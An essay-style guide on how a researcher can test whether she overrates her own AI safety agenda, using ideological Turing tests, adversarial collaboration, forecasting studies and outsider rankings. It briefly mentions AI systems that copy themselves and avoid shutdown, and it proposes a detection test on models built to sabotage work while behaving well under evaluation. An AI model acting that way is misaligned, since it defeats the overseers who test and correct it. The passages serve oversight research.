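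People the judges rated highly didn't change their attitudes more than the others. Those who won on both argument and authenticity changed their positions slightly less immediately after the activity. This comparison pools people who argued for their own side with people who argued for the opposite one, so it is weak evidence about whether good imitators learn more. But it gives Nadia no reason to take a high score as a sign that she has become more open-minded.

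She also shouldn't assume that any change in her view is an improvement. Little and Nunnari found that having to argue for a ballot measure biased people towards it, and writing in favour of evaluations could likewise bias her towards them. She has spent four years arguing for interpretability, so a push in the other direction may bring her closer to a fair view, but nobody knows how large a push she needs.

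### Can you understand a view and still have a decisive argument against it?

Some people think a good enough pass would prove more than understanding. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* describes a much harder test, in which you have to fool expert observers through a long debate without leaving out relevant information or making the other side look irrational. You also have to answer every argument you would normally use against the position.

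The post claims that nobody can pass this test while holding a decisive argument against the other side. If you had one, the observers could raise it while you were defending that side, and you would have no answer that looked rational. You might still disagree with the other side because you started from different assumptions, but you couldn't have a decisive argument for preferring your assumptions, since the observers could raise that too.

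A reply to the post accepts that the claim follows from the definition, but points out that people can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. The other side might abandon its position if it learned what you know, or might have no good answer to your objection. You would then fail however well you understood the position, because nobody could defend it against what you know. Caplan's original test only checks whether you understand what the other side believes, and some of what people believe is wrong.

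The reply seems right, so Nadia shouldn't treat failure on the harder test as proof of bias. But she could still use the test to find out whether her best objection is as strong as she thinks. Suppose she believes that evaluations are useless because models recognise them. If she can't think of an answer while playing an evaluations researcher, she should ask Tom for his. He might say that a model which tries its best on a test reveals what it can do whether or not it recognises the test, and that researchers can measure how much recognition changes its behaviour. If she hadn't thought of this, she was missing part of his case. If neither Tom nor his colleagues can answer her, her objection is a good one, since they are the people most motivated to refute it.

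### Should she improve the rival's argument instead?

Steelmanning means addressing the strongest version of an argument, even if it isn't the version the other person gave. Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, thinks people should mostly try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs) and keep steelmanning for special cases. People who replace someone's belief with a better one may never find out what that person believes. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, who finds that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resemble his views. Bensinger also wants the test to be about beliefs and reasoning, not the ability to imitate the other side's jargon.

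Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, takes the opposite view. He usually cares much more about what is true than about what someone else believes. He couldn't pass an ITT for extrasensory perception and doesn't think he needs to, since he already has strong reasons to doubt it. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass his ITT first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. If he can repair a flawed criticism, he learns more from answering the repaired version, just as a programmer might fix a colleague's suggestion before using it.

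But Davis makes an exception for people who seem to want something other than the truth, such as acclaim for their own theories. If they keep misrepresenting him, he asks them to repeat his view in their own words. He also recommends an ITT for people who think they are steelmanning an argument but are making it worse. A researcher who suspects herself of rationalizing has reason to worry that both descriptions fit her.

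Nadia should therefore pass the ITT before she tries to improve the argument for evaluations. If she begins by steelmanning, she will probably build the case that an interpretability researcher finds most natural, and may leave out whatever she has been avoiding. She should still steelman after passing, because the importance of evaluations depends on the best case for them, which their supporters may not have made yet. Tom might defend evaluations by saying that companies need tests before they release a model. Nadia might notice that her own field also needs good tests to find out whether its tools work.

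### Asking rivals to correct a summary

According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers were impressively good at predicting the field's overall views on how promising different research directions are. That is encouraging, but Nadia could know how many of her colleagues favour evaluations without knowing why.

A discussion from late 2021 shows how hard it is, even for a specialist, to get another researcher's reasons right. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had debated the risks of advanced AI with Richard Ngo. Rohin Shah summarized the debate for the Alignment Newsletter and emailed the summary to both men, asking them to check that he hadn't misrepresented them. The replies appear in a log of conversations between Shah and Yudkowsky.

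Shah presented one line of reasoning as Yudkowsky's main argument. Yudkowsky asked people not to do this, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised different things for someone else. He also rejected a sentence predicting catastrophe unless people learned to control which goals an AI system's plans serve, because he didn't think about the problem in those terms and didn't want to rule out other solutions. He preferred to say that people should expect a catastrophe by default.

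They disagreed most sharply about whether limited AI systems could save the world by doing alignment research. Shah's draft had Yudkowsky calling this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible at all, because any system able to do such powerful work would be dangerous. Shah explained that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had described the idea as one of the more plausible miracles. He then proposed writing instead that AI systems which helped enough to make a difference would almost certainly be dangerous already.

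Ngo had corrections too. He had meant any system without world-destroying levels of intelligence and agency, not only "narrow" AI. He also wasn't counting on people's refusal to carry out destructive plans to make such systems safe, since he thought plenty of people would be willing to carry them out.

Shah revised the summary and published it. His first draft had listed his own disagreements with Yudkowsky. For example, he expected AI systems to improve gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. So he could say where they differed and still misstate parts of Yudkowsky's view.

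This was not an ITT, since both men knew who had written the summary and nobody had to pick it out from genuine ones. Some of their corrections were about wording, but several changed the meaning, and Shah might not have found those errors by rereading his own draft.

Nadia could do the same with a page on the case for evaluations, which would take far less effort than recruiting seventeen researchers. She should send it to several people on different teams and ask them to mark mistakes about what they believe separately from wording they would change. She should count only the mistakes in her first draft, because the second will include her rivals' corrections.

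## Adversarial collaboration

Nadia may describe the case for evaluations accurately and still think Tom overrates it. To test part of their disagreement, they could try an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who expect different results design and run a study together. Neither can quietly choose a method that favours their own side, because the other has to agree to it. People who have finished such projects mostly think well of the research, but few have abandoned the view they started with.

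### Kahneman's extra 15 IQ points

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying. Several times, he designed an experiment and she agreed that the result he expected would contradict her theory. Each time, he got that result, and within minutes she found a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. Treisman then designed a test of his view. Her prediction came true, but he explained the result away too, and neither of them changed their mind.

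Kahneman calls this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people become much cleverer when they have an unwelcome result to explain. Before an experiment, they reason forward from their theory. They can't easily think of the extra assumption that would reconcile the theory with their opponent's prediction, so they concede that such a result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can find the assumption much more easily by working backwards. They then feel that their only mistake was to accept a bad test.

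So Nadia could sincerely promise to give up interpretability if her tools fail a test, and just as sincerely take the promise back afterwards.

Kahneman later ran experiments with three sets of critics. The results were messy each time, and both sides made predictions that failed. He came to see this as a good outcome. Researchers tend to choose experiments that will support their theory, often without realising it, while an opponent pushes for ones that might contradict it.

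Kahneman's work with Klein on expert intuition involved no experiments. It took six or seven years, and colleagues on both sides objected to it. The two men became warm friends and agreed on when to trust intuition, but Klein still admired experts and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing smug ones fail.

### The procedure

Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, disagreed about why people sometimes judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. According to *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, Hertwig thought people were misunderstanding the word "and". The two ran experiments with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three then published a protocol for others to follow.

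The adversaries first agree on what they disagree about. In the blog post *Adversarial Collaboration*, Schwitzgebel (2021) advises choosing a partner who will give their real reasons for a belief, so that refuting those reasons would change their mind. A partner who argues like a lawyer will respond to a refutation by producing new reasons.

Next they design a test that both accept. Two of Schwitzgebel's collaborations failed at an early stage. One ended when it became clear that the approach one member favoured would never satisfy the other two. In the other, he thought he and his adversary had agreed that one of the adversary's earlier studies was a poor test, so they began piloting alternatives. But the adversary secretly kept collecting data for the earlier study. When the result became statistically significant, a journal quickly accepted the study, and the adversary saw no need for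 further evidence.

Before collecting any data, each side writes down what it predicts and which results would change its mind. Kahneman's protocol also requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and lets each propose another experiment afterwards. The losing side can use that experiment to test any objection it thinks of after seeing the results.

An arbiter whom both sides trust settles disputes and keeps the records. Kahneman found that the arbiter needs to take a lot of notes, because people later argue about exactly what they predicted. In larger projects, neutral laboratories collect the data.

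Finally, the adversaries publish whatever they find, as they agreed to at the start. Schwitzgebel recommends that they describe the methods and results together but leave room for separate conclusions, because they will probably still disagree about what the results mean.

### What participants say about it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied, including three arbiters. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but most also thought the research was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of them were hesitant. One would not, and one had retired and didn't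 answer that question.

Isch and colleagues also asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 per cent described a change, 24 per cent said there had been none, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer, for example that the study had shown when each side's intuition held. Those who described a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

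No respondent said the results favoured their opponent. Perhaps the people who lost didn't reply, or didn't think they had lost. The arbiters offered a kinder explanation, that most results really were mixed. One arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the evidence hadn't yet justified doing so.

These figures are weak evidence of how a new collaboration is likely to go. Two-thirds of the 87 people Isch and colleagues contacted didn't reply, so the share of the 87 who would describe a change could be anywhere from 11 to 78 per cent. More seriously, every reply came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. Isch and colleagues knew of one project whose members had given up on a joint paper, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Collaborations that collapse early, as Schwitzgebel's two did,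 usually leave no paper to find, so the survey probably makes collaboration look more successful than it is.

Isch and colleagues also relied on people's memories and didn't measure their beliefs before and after. They suspect that researchers who doubt their own theory are especially reluctant to take part. If so, Nadia's willingness to try is slightly reassuring, though an overconfident researcher would also be willing.

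In *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, Cowan and colleagues (2020) describe several years of joint experiments by three laboratories with different theories of working memory. They argue that such collaborations rarely lead senior researchers to give up a favourite theory, but do make their theories more alike, because each theory has to account for the same results.

The most expensive adversarial collaborations so far are about consciousness. Kahneman reports that the Templeton Foundation is spending $20 million on five of them, whose members must promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He predicted that the members would break this promise. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists*, the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni says it is still an open question whether people can change their minds.

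In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the results of an adversarial collaboration in *Nature*, having recorded the brain activity of 256 people to compare two theories. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as someone saw an image, but the recordings didn't show this. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image disappeared, and this was mostly missing. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct, so its supporters could still cite evidence for it.

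*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), a paper from another consciousness project, explains that an experiment can compare theories only if each of them predicts a result. Some theories need extra assumptions to predict anything, and their supporters then have little confidence in the prediction. Researchers looking for a test that suits everyone can end up with one that hardly matters to any of the theories.

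### Two months of arguing about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has used adversarial collaboration to study disagreement about AI risk, with forecasts in place of experiments. It had already held a tournament in 2022, in which specialists and generalist forecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much. Critics suggested that the two sides hadn't engaged properly.

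Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people held in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent forecasting record, and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

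The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, so those three might have moved just as far without talking to any sceptics.

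The two groups don't seem to have still disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed much the same arguments for the other side's view as the other side did. This was easier than an ideological Turing test, since nobody had to pass as an opponent, but it suggests that Nadia and Tom could understand each other well and still disagree strongly.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them. They spent longer on four questions, one about economic growth by 2070 and three about whether particular events would happen by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk if it didn't happen, and compared each sceptic with each concerned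 participant, making 121 pairs. The medians below can come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned / sceptics | Risk if it doesn't: concerned / sceptics | Expected disagreement, median pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% | 5.35% less |
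| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% | 2.11% less |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% | Almost no change |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% | 1.64% more |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% | 10.33% more |

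The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find the abilities in the first row. The median pair for this question were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely change their view. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. By the report's measure, learning the answer would reduce this pair's disagreement by an average of 5.35 per cent, or about 1.2 points.

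Several cruxes together might explain more, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that combined them. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently give themselves more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, since that alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1 per cent.

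For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters did, and the concerned group if alignment researchers did. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if alignment researchers changed theirs. Nadia could ask herself whether one interpretability researcher leaving the field would influence her more than a good experiment by Tom. If so, it might be because she trusts her colleague's judgement, or because she wants to keep agreeing with her friends.

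The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within a thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the median concerned participant. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics also wanted real demonstrations of danger, while concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. An event in 2030 can do little to settle these disagreements about timing and evidence.

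### What forecasters have learned since

Short-term results haven't shown which side to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one important question. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

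The maths crux in the table may also have come true already. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. However, the forecasts from 2023 suggest that this wouldn't have brought the two groups any closer.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve in 2030 will help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks. Until then, neither group can use its forecasting record to show that its views are right.

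*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast and concluded that people who disagree about existential risk mostly have different beliefs about cause and effect, not different moral values. This is mildly encouraging for joint research, because experiments can provide evidence about causal beliefs. But *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says that even the institute's list of cruxes, the best attempt of its kind, didn't help its author update a model of the world. A probability is of limited use to Nadia if she can't see the reasoning behind it.

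### A joint test for Nadia and Tom

Nadia and Tom can't run an experiment on which agenda matters more, but they can test a narrower claim that bears on it. Nadia thinks examining a model's internals will catch dangerous models that behave well whenever they recognise a test, while Tom thinks well-disguised tests will catch more of them.

Nadia and Tom ask a third group to act as arbiter and prepare 40 versions of a model as large as the ones companies deploy. Twenty sabotage certain kinds of work but behave well when they recognise a test, and the other 20 are harmless. Nadia and Tom each suggest types of sabotage for half of the dangerous versions, so neither controls the design, and the arbiter keeps the details secret. Nadia's team may only examine the models' internals, and Tom's may only test their behaviour. Both teams get the same computing budget and three weeks. A team forfeits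 if it flags more than two harmless models, because otherwise it could catch every dangerous one by flagging all 40.

Nadia predicts that her team will catch 16 saboteurs and Tom's will catch 8. Tom predicts 15 for his team and 7 for hers. They agree to call any gap smaller than seven a draw, because if each method had a 50 per cent chance of catching each saboteur, independently of the other, a gap of seven or more would occur by luck about 4 per cent of the time. With only 20 saboteurs, there is still roughly a 30 per cent chance of a draw even if Nadia is exactly right about how good the two methods are.

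They also need to write down what a defeat would mean. According to Nadia's list of cruxes, interpretability is worth 13 units if her tools work on large models and 3 if they don't. She thought there was a 30 per cent chance that they don't. She should switch to evaluations once she puts that chance above 60 per cent, because at 60 per cent interpretability is worth 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 = 7 units, the same as evaluations.

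A defeat would raise Nadia's estimate from 30 per cent to 60 only if it were 3.5 times as likely when the tools don't work as when they do. If she thinks beforehand that it would be only twice as likely, a defeat would raise her estimate to just 46 per cent, which wouldn't be enough to change her mind. She and Tom should then find a more demanding test before spending three weeks on this one.

A third team that used both methods would make the result more useful. Companies can both examine a model and test it, so someone deciding where to work needs to know how much each method adds to the other. If Tom's team caught 15 saboteurs and the combined team caught 19, Nadia's tools could be valuable even though her team lost.

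Nadia could do all of this and still fool herself. She might choose a timid opponent or insist on a test that her tools are sure to pass. If she loses, she might decide that both sides were partly right, as most people in her position seem to do. The arbiter can make it harder for her to fool herself by judging whether the result met the conditions she wrote down, and by recording her estimates before the test, just after it and six months later. If she lowers her estimate just after the test but has returned to the original six months later, she should be able to say what new evidence she found.

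Even a clear result would leave much of the dispute unresolved. The experiment tests today's tools on saboteurs that people built on purpose, but an agenda's importance depends on how well its future tools will work on AI systems that may hide their behaviour in other ways. The experiment also doesn't measure how likely such systems are, how much harm they would do, or how many more people could usefully work on either agenda.

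If Tom's team won 17 to 6, Nadia could accept the result and reasonably argue that interpretability is a young field whose tools will improve. To avoid using that argument to defend her agenda indefinitely, she would need to predict how many of the 20 saboteurs her tools will catch in two years, and let Tom's arbiter run the test again then.

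## Rankings of agendas by outsiders

Nadia and Tom both have a stake in which agenda matters more, and their joint experiment can't settle that question. They could ask people who have nothing to gain from either answer. Informed outsiders are hard to find, because the people who know most about an agenda usually work on it.

### Running the ranking

Nadia asks an organiser to find twelve judges, since she would be tempted to choose friendly ones. The judges might be machine-learning academics, security engineers, or alignment researchers who work on a third agenda. The organiser records each judge's specialty, employer and funder. Nadia can veto two judges before the ranking but none afterwards, so that she can't dismiss a low rating by saying the judge doesn't understand interpretability.

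A supporter of each agenda writes a two-page case for it, covering the problem, the results so far, and what ten more researchers could achieve in three years. One editor then rewrites all the cases in the same style and removes the names. The judges will still recognise an agenda such as interpretability, but they won't know whether a friend or a famous researcher wrote the case for it.

Each judge works alone and rates how much good one more researcher of average ability would do on each agenda, from 0 to 10, where 8 means twice as much good as 4. Asking about an average researcher keeps Nadia's own talent out of the rating. The judges also give their reasons. Nadia can check a reason such as "tools that find deception in one model often miss it in another", but "I hear it's overhyped" suggests that the judge is repeating someone else's opinion.

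Before Nadia sees the judges' ratings, she writes down how much weight she will give them. Suppose she chooses half, she rates interpretability 8 and evaluations 6, and the judges' averages are 5 and 7. Both agendas then come out at 6.5. She is twice as productive on interpretability, so she should keep working on it, even if she adopts the judges' ratings completely, since 2 × 5 is more than 7. But she would no longer have grounds for recommending interpretability over evaluations to newcomers who would be equally good at either.

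### What a gap between insiders and outsiders means

The simplest way to compare the two groups is to subtract one average from the other:

gap = insiders' mean rating − outsiders' mean rating

If interpretability researchers rate their agenda 8 on average and outsiders rate it 5, the difference may reflect bias, but it could also arise without any.

Suppose 100 newcomers make honest but imprecise guesses about how promising interpretability is. Fifty guess 8 and join, while the other 50 guess 5 and go elsewhere. Insiders now rate interpretability 3 points higher than outsiders do, although nobody has rationalized anything. If the newcomers' errors cancel out, the right rating is the average, 6.5, and the insiders' rating is 1.5 points too high. Nadia therefore has a reason to lower her rating even if she is sure she isn't rationalizing.

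Like the neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe, insiders may also have noticed things that outsiders haven't. If that explains the whole gap, the right rating is 8. Or the insiders may have joined with the same opinion as everyone else, learned nothing about the agenda's importance, and grown attached to it, in which case 5 may be right.

Outsiders can be biased too, particularly if they work on a rival agenda. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research developed AI control, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models, had probably been "pretty bad" for the field because its researchers could have done something else. He wasn't just favouring control, since he was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its own ambitious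 work. But control competes with interpretability for researchers, so anyone using his rating should know where he works.

### Ratings before and after people join

Asking the same people to rate an agenda several times would help explain why insiders and outsiders rate it differently. For example, researchers could ask people to rate interpretability when they apply for a job in it, after they accept but before they start, and a year later. Outsiders would rate it on the same dates.

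| Date | People who join | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Accepted, not yet started | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| One year later | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Two of the three points existed before anyone joined, so they come from who chose to apply. The next half point appeared before the new recruits had done any of the work, so attachment is a more likely cause than knowledge. The last half point could come from either. To find out, the organiser can show outsiders the evidence that the recruits say changed their minds. If the outsiders' average also rises by half a point, the evidence probably explains the change. If it doesn't, the recruits may still know something that they can't yet put into words.

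The organiser has to keep surveying people after they leave. Suppose ten people join, and six rate the agenda 8 while four rate it 5.5, for an average of 7. If the four with lower ratings leave within a year, the average among those who remain rises to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who surveyed only current staff would mistake the rise for a sign that staff had learned more or become biased.

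A fellowship could run a better test by taking participants who are equally willing to work on either of two agendas and assigning them at random. Their earlier opinions then couldn't explain any later difference in their ratings. There seem to be no published ratings of this kind for alignment. Nadia can no longer give the rating she would have given interpretability before she joined four years ago, but her emails and job applications from that time may be a better guide to what she thought than her memory is.

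### How close should the judges be to the work?

Two large studies of medical grants suggest that reviewers close to a topic know more about it, but the studies differ on whether these reviewers also rate it more favorably.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) examined almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists tend to get more citations, so Li had to separate closeness from quality. To do this, Li compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

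Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, the same effect as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But close reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad. Li measured quality by later publications and citations, and included rejected applications by matching their titles to papers the applicants published anyway. By this measure, treating close applicants like everyone else would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3 per cent.

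These figures come from a draft. The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 per cent. Citations are an imperfect measure here, though, because a fashionable topic can attract them whether or not it deserves its funding.

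Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 proposals on endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, producing 2,130 scores. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities, and reviewers didn't know who else was scoring the same proposals.

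Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator's work was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Ranking the proposals by only their closest evaluators' scores, instead of everyone's, moved each proposal by 32 places on average. They think closer evaluators were harsher because they could see more of a proposal's flaws. They found no sign of self-interest, which they would have expected to be strongest for the very closest proposals.

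The studies may have reached different results because NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee. The two measures of closeness also pick out different people. Reviewers have probably found the work they cite useful, but they can share keywords with researchers whose work they think is wrong. NIH reviewers may also have wanted more money for their own fields.

Alignment is more like the NIH in these respects because it is a small field whose members know one another and discuss agendas openly. Insiders who judge in the usual way will therefore probably be too kind to their own agenda, but they may be its sharpest critics if they judge anonymous cases by themselves. Nadia's organiser could add two interpretability researchers from other teams to the panel and report their ratings separately.

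Neither study shows who can best compare whole fields, because the evaluators compared proposals within medicine and did not judge whether, for example, endocrinology deserved more money than cardiology. Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores, however close their own expertise was to the topic. A low outside rating is therefore weaker evidence against a very unusual agenda than against an established one.

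The panel also has to be large enough. The scores in the medical school's competition had a standard deviation of 2.6. If ratings of an agenda varied as much, and twelve insiders and twelve outsiders gave one each, the gap between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. A gap of 3 points would be hard to explain by chance, but a gap of 1 could easily be due to chance.

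### Does skill at research make someone a good judge?

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks people take his big-picture views too seriously. After his research talks, they ask whether interpretability will help with alignment, and assume he knows because he is good at the research. He argues that strategy is a different skill, and that researchers can hold bad opinions about it that the quick feedback from their experiments doesn't correct.

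Nanda thinks research experience is of some use for this, because it gives people time to think about the problem and a sense of what a method may eventually be able to do. He counts groundbreaking work as better evidence of strategic judgment than ordinary papers, especially if someone has done it more than once, but he takes it mainly as evidence that they can pursue an ambitious goal, not that they can tell which goals will matter. A strategist also needs enough technical knowledge to notice when they are badly confused, but doesn't need to know every recent paper.

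Evidence from Italy seems at first to point the other way. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied a national system that randomly draws volunteers to sit on the committees that qualify academics for promotion. When one member's publication record was one standard deviation above average rather than average, the candidates the committee approved as associate professors were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, from a baseline of 17 per cent. They also received more citations, while rejected candidates received fewer.

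So strong researchers seem to be better at spotting other strong researchers. But choosing people who will publish influential papers is much closer to a researcher's own work than choosing which field most needs people. This evidence therefore doesn't refute Nanda's argument, which is a little more convincing because he would lose influence if people accepted it.

An unbiased outsider, such as a famous computer scientist, may have nothing useful to say about alignment strategy if they have never thought about it. The organiser should ask potential judges for evidence of strategic judgment, such as past predictions, with dates, about which safety methods AI companies would be using by now. Few people will have made any, which is a good reason for Nadia not to rely only on the panel's ratings.

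### The rankings that already exist

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks technical research on AI reliability and security, but the ranking comes mostly from insiders. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, many of them lead authors on important papers about the survey's topics, and 53 took part. They asked participants to choose the categories that matched their expertise, then rate the research areas within them.

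Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, respectively, and multiplied them to score how promising each area was, out of 25.

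| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 7–8 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting models to report what they know) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
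| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 | 9 |

Different people rated different areas in this table, so evaluations may have come first only because evaluations researchers are more generous raters. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate their own areas would make any bias more uniform. If everyone exaggerated equally, the order would be about right, but the survey was anonymous and they couldn't check whether people favoured their own work. They also had no average rating from outsiders to compare with the insiders' ratings.

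The top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen to sixth.

The ranking also depends on the question. *Iterated distillation and amplification*, a method in which people use AI assistants to help them supervise the training of more capable ones, scored poorly partly because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. Yet *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares alignment techniques by the number of ways they could fail, puts it in the top two, alongside Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. Counting possible failures ignores the fact that both techniques are expensive compared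 with less safe ways of building AI. A researcher could choose the question that flatters their agenda, so Nadia should settle the wording before anyone answers.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a larger survey, in which about 125 alignment researchers rated how promising directions across the field were, from "very unpromising" to "very promising", then predicted how the community would rate them. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theoretical work. Respondents gave their role in the field and could name their employer, but an employer is only a rough guide to someone's agenda. AE Studio recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 60 per cent had been in the field for less than two years.

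The researchers predicted one another's ratings well, but that is to be expected whether they reached the same conclusion independently or copied it from one another. They also thought current research was not on track to solve alignment and left many possible approaches unexplored. AE Studio suspects evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That may be right, but AE Studio has a stake in this explanation because it pursues neglected approaches itself.

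An agenda's headcount can't substitute for a ranking by outsiders. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on that agenda, which applies simple interpretability tools to immediate safety problems. The editors did not hold a vote. They asked ten friends to review a draft of the whole review, then asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. This is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but it leaves the final check of each agenda to insiders. Arb Research's review also used only public information and mostly captured work that is easy to write papers about, so agendas whose researchers publish little may look smaller than they are.

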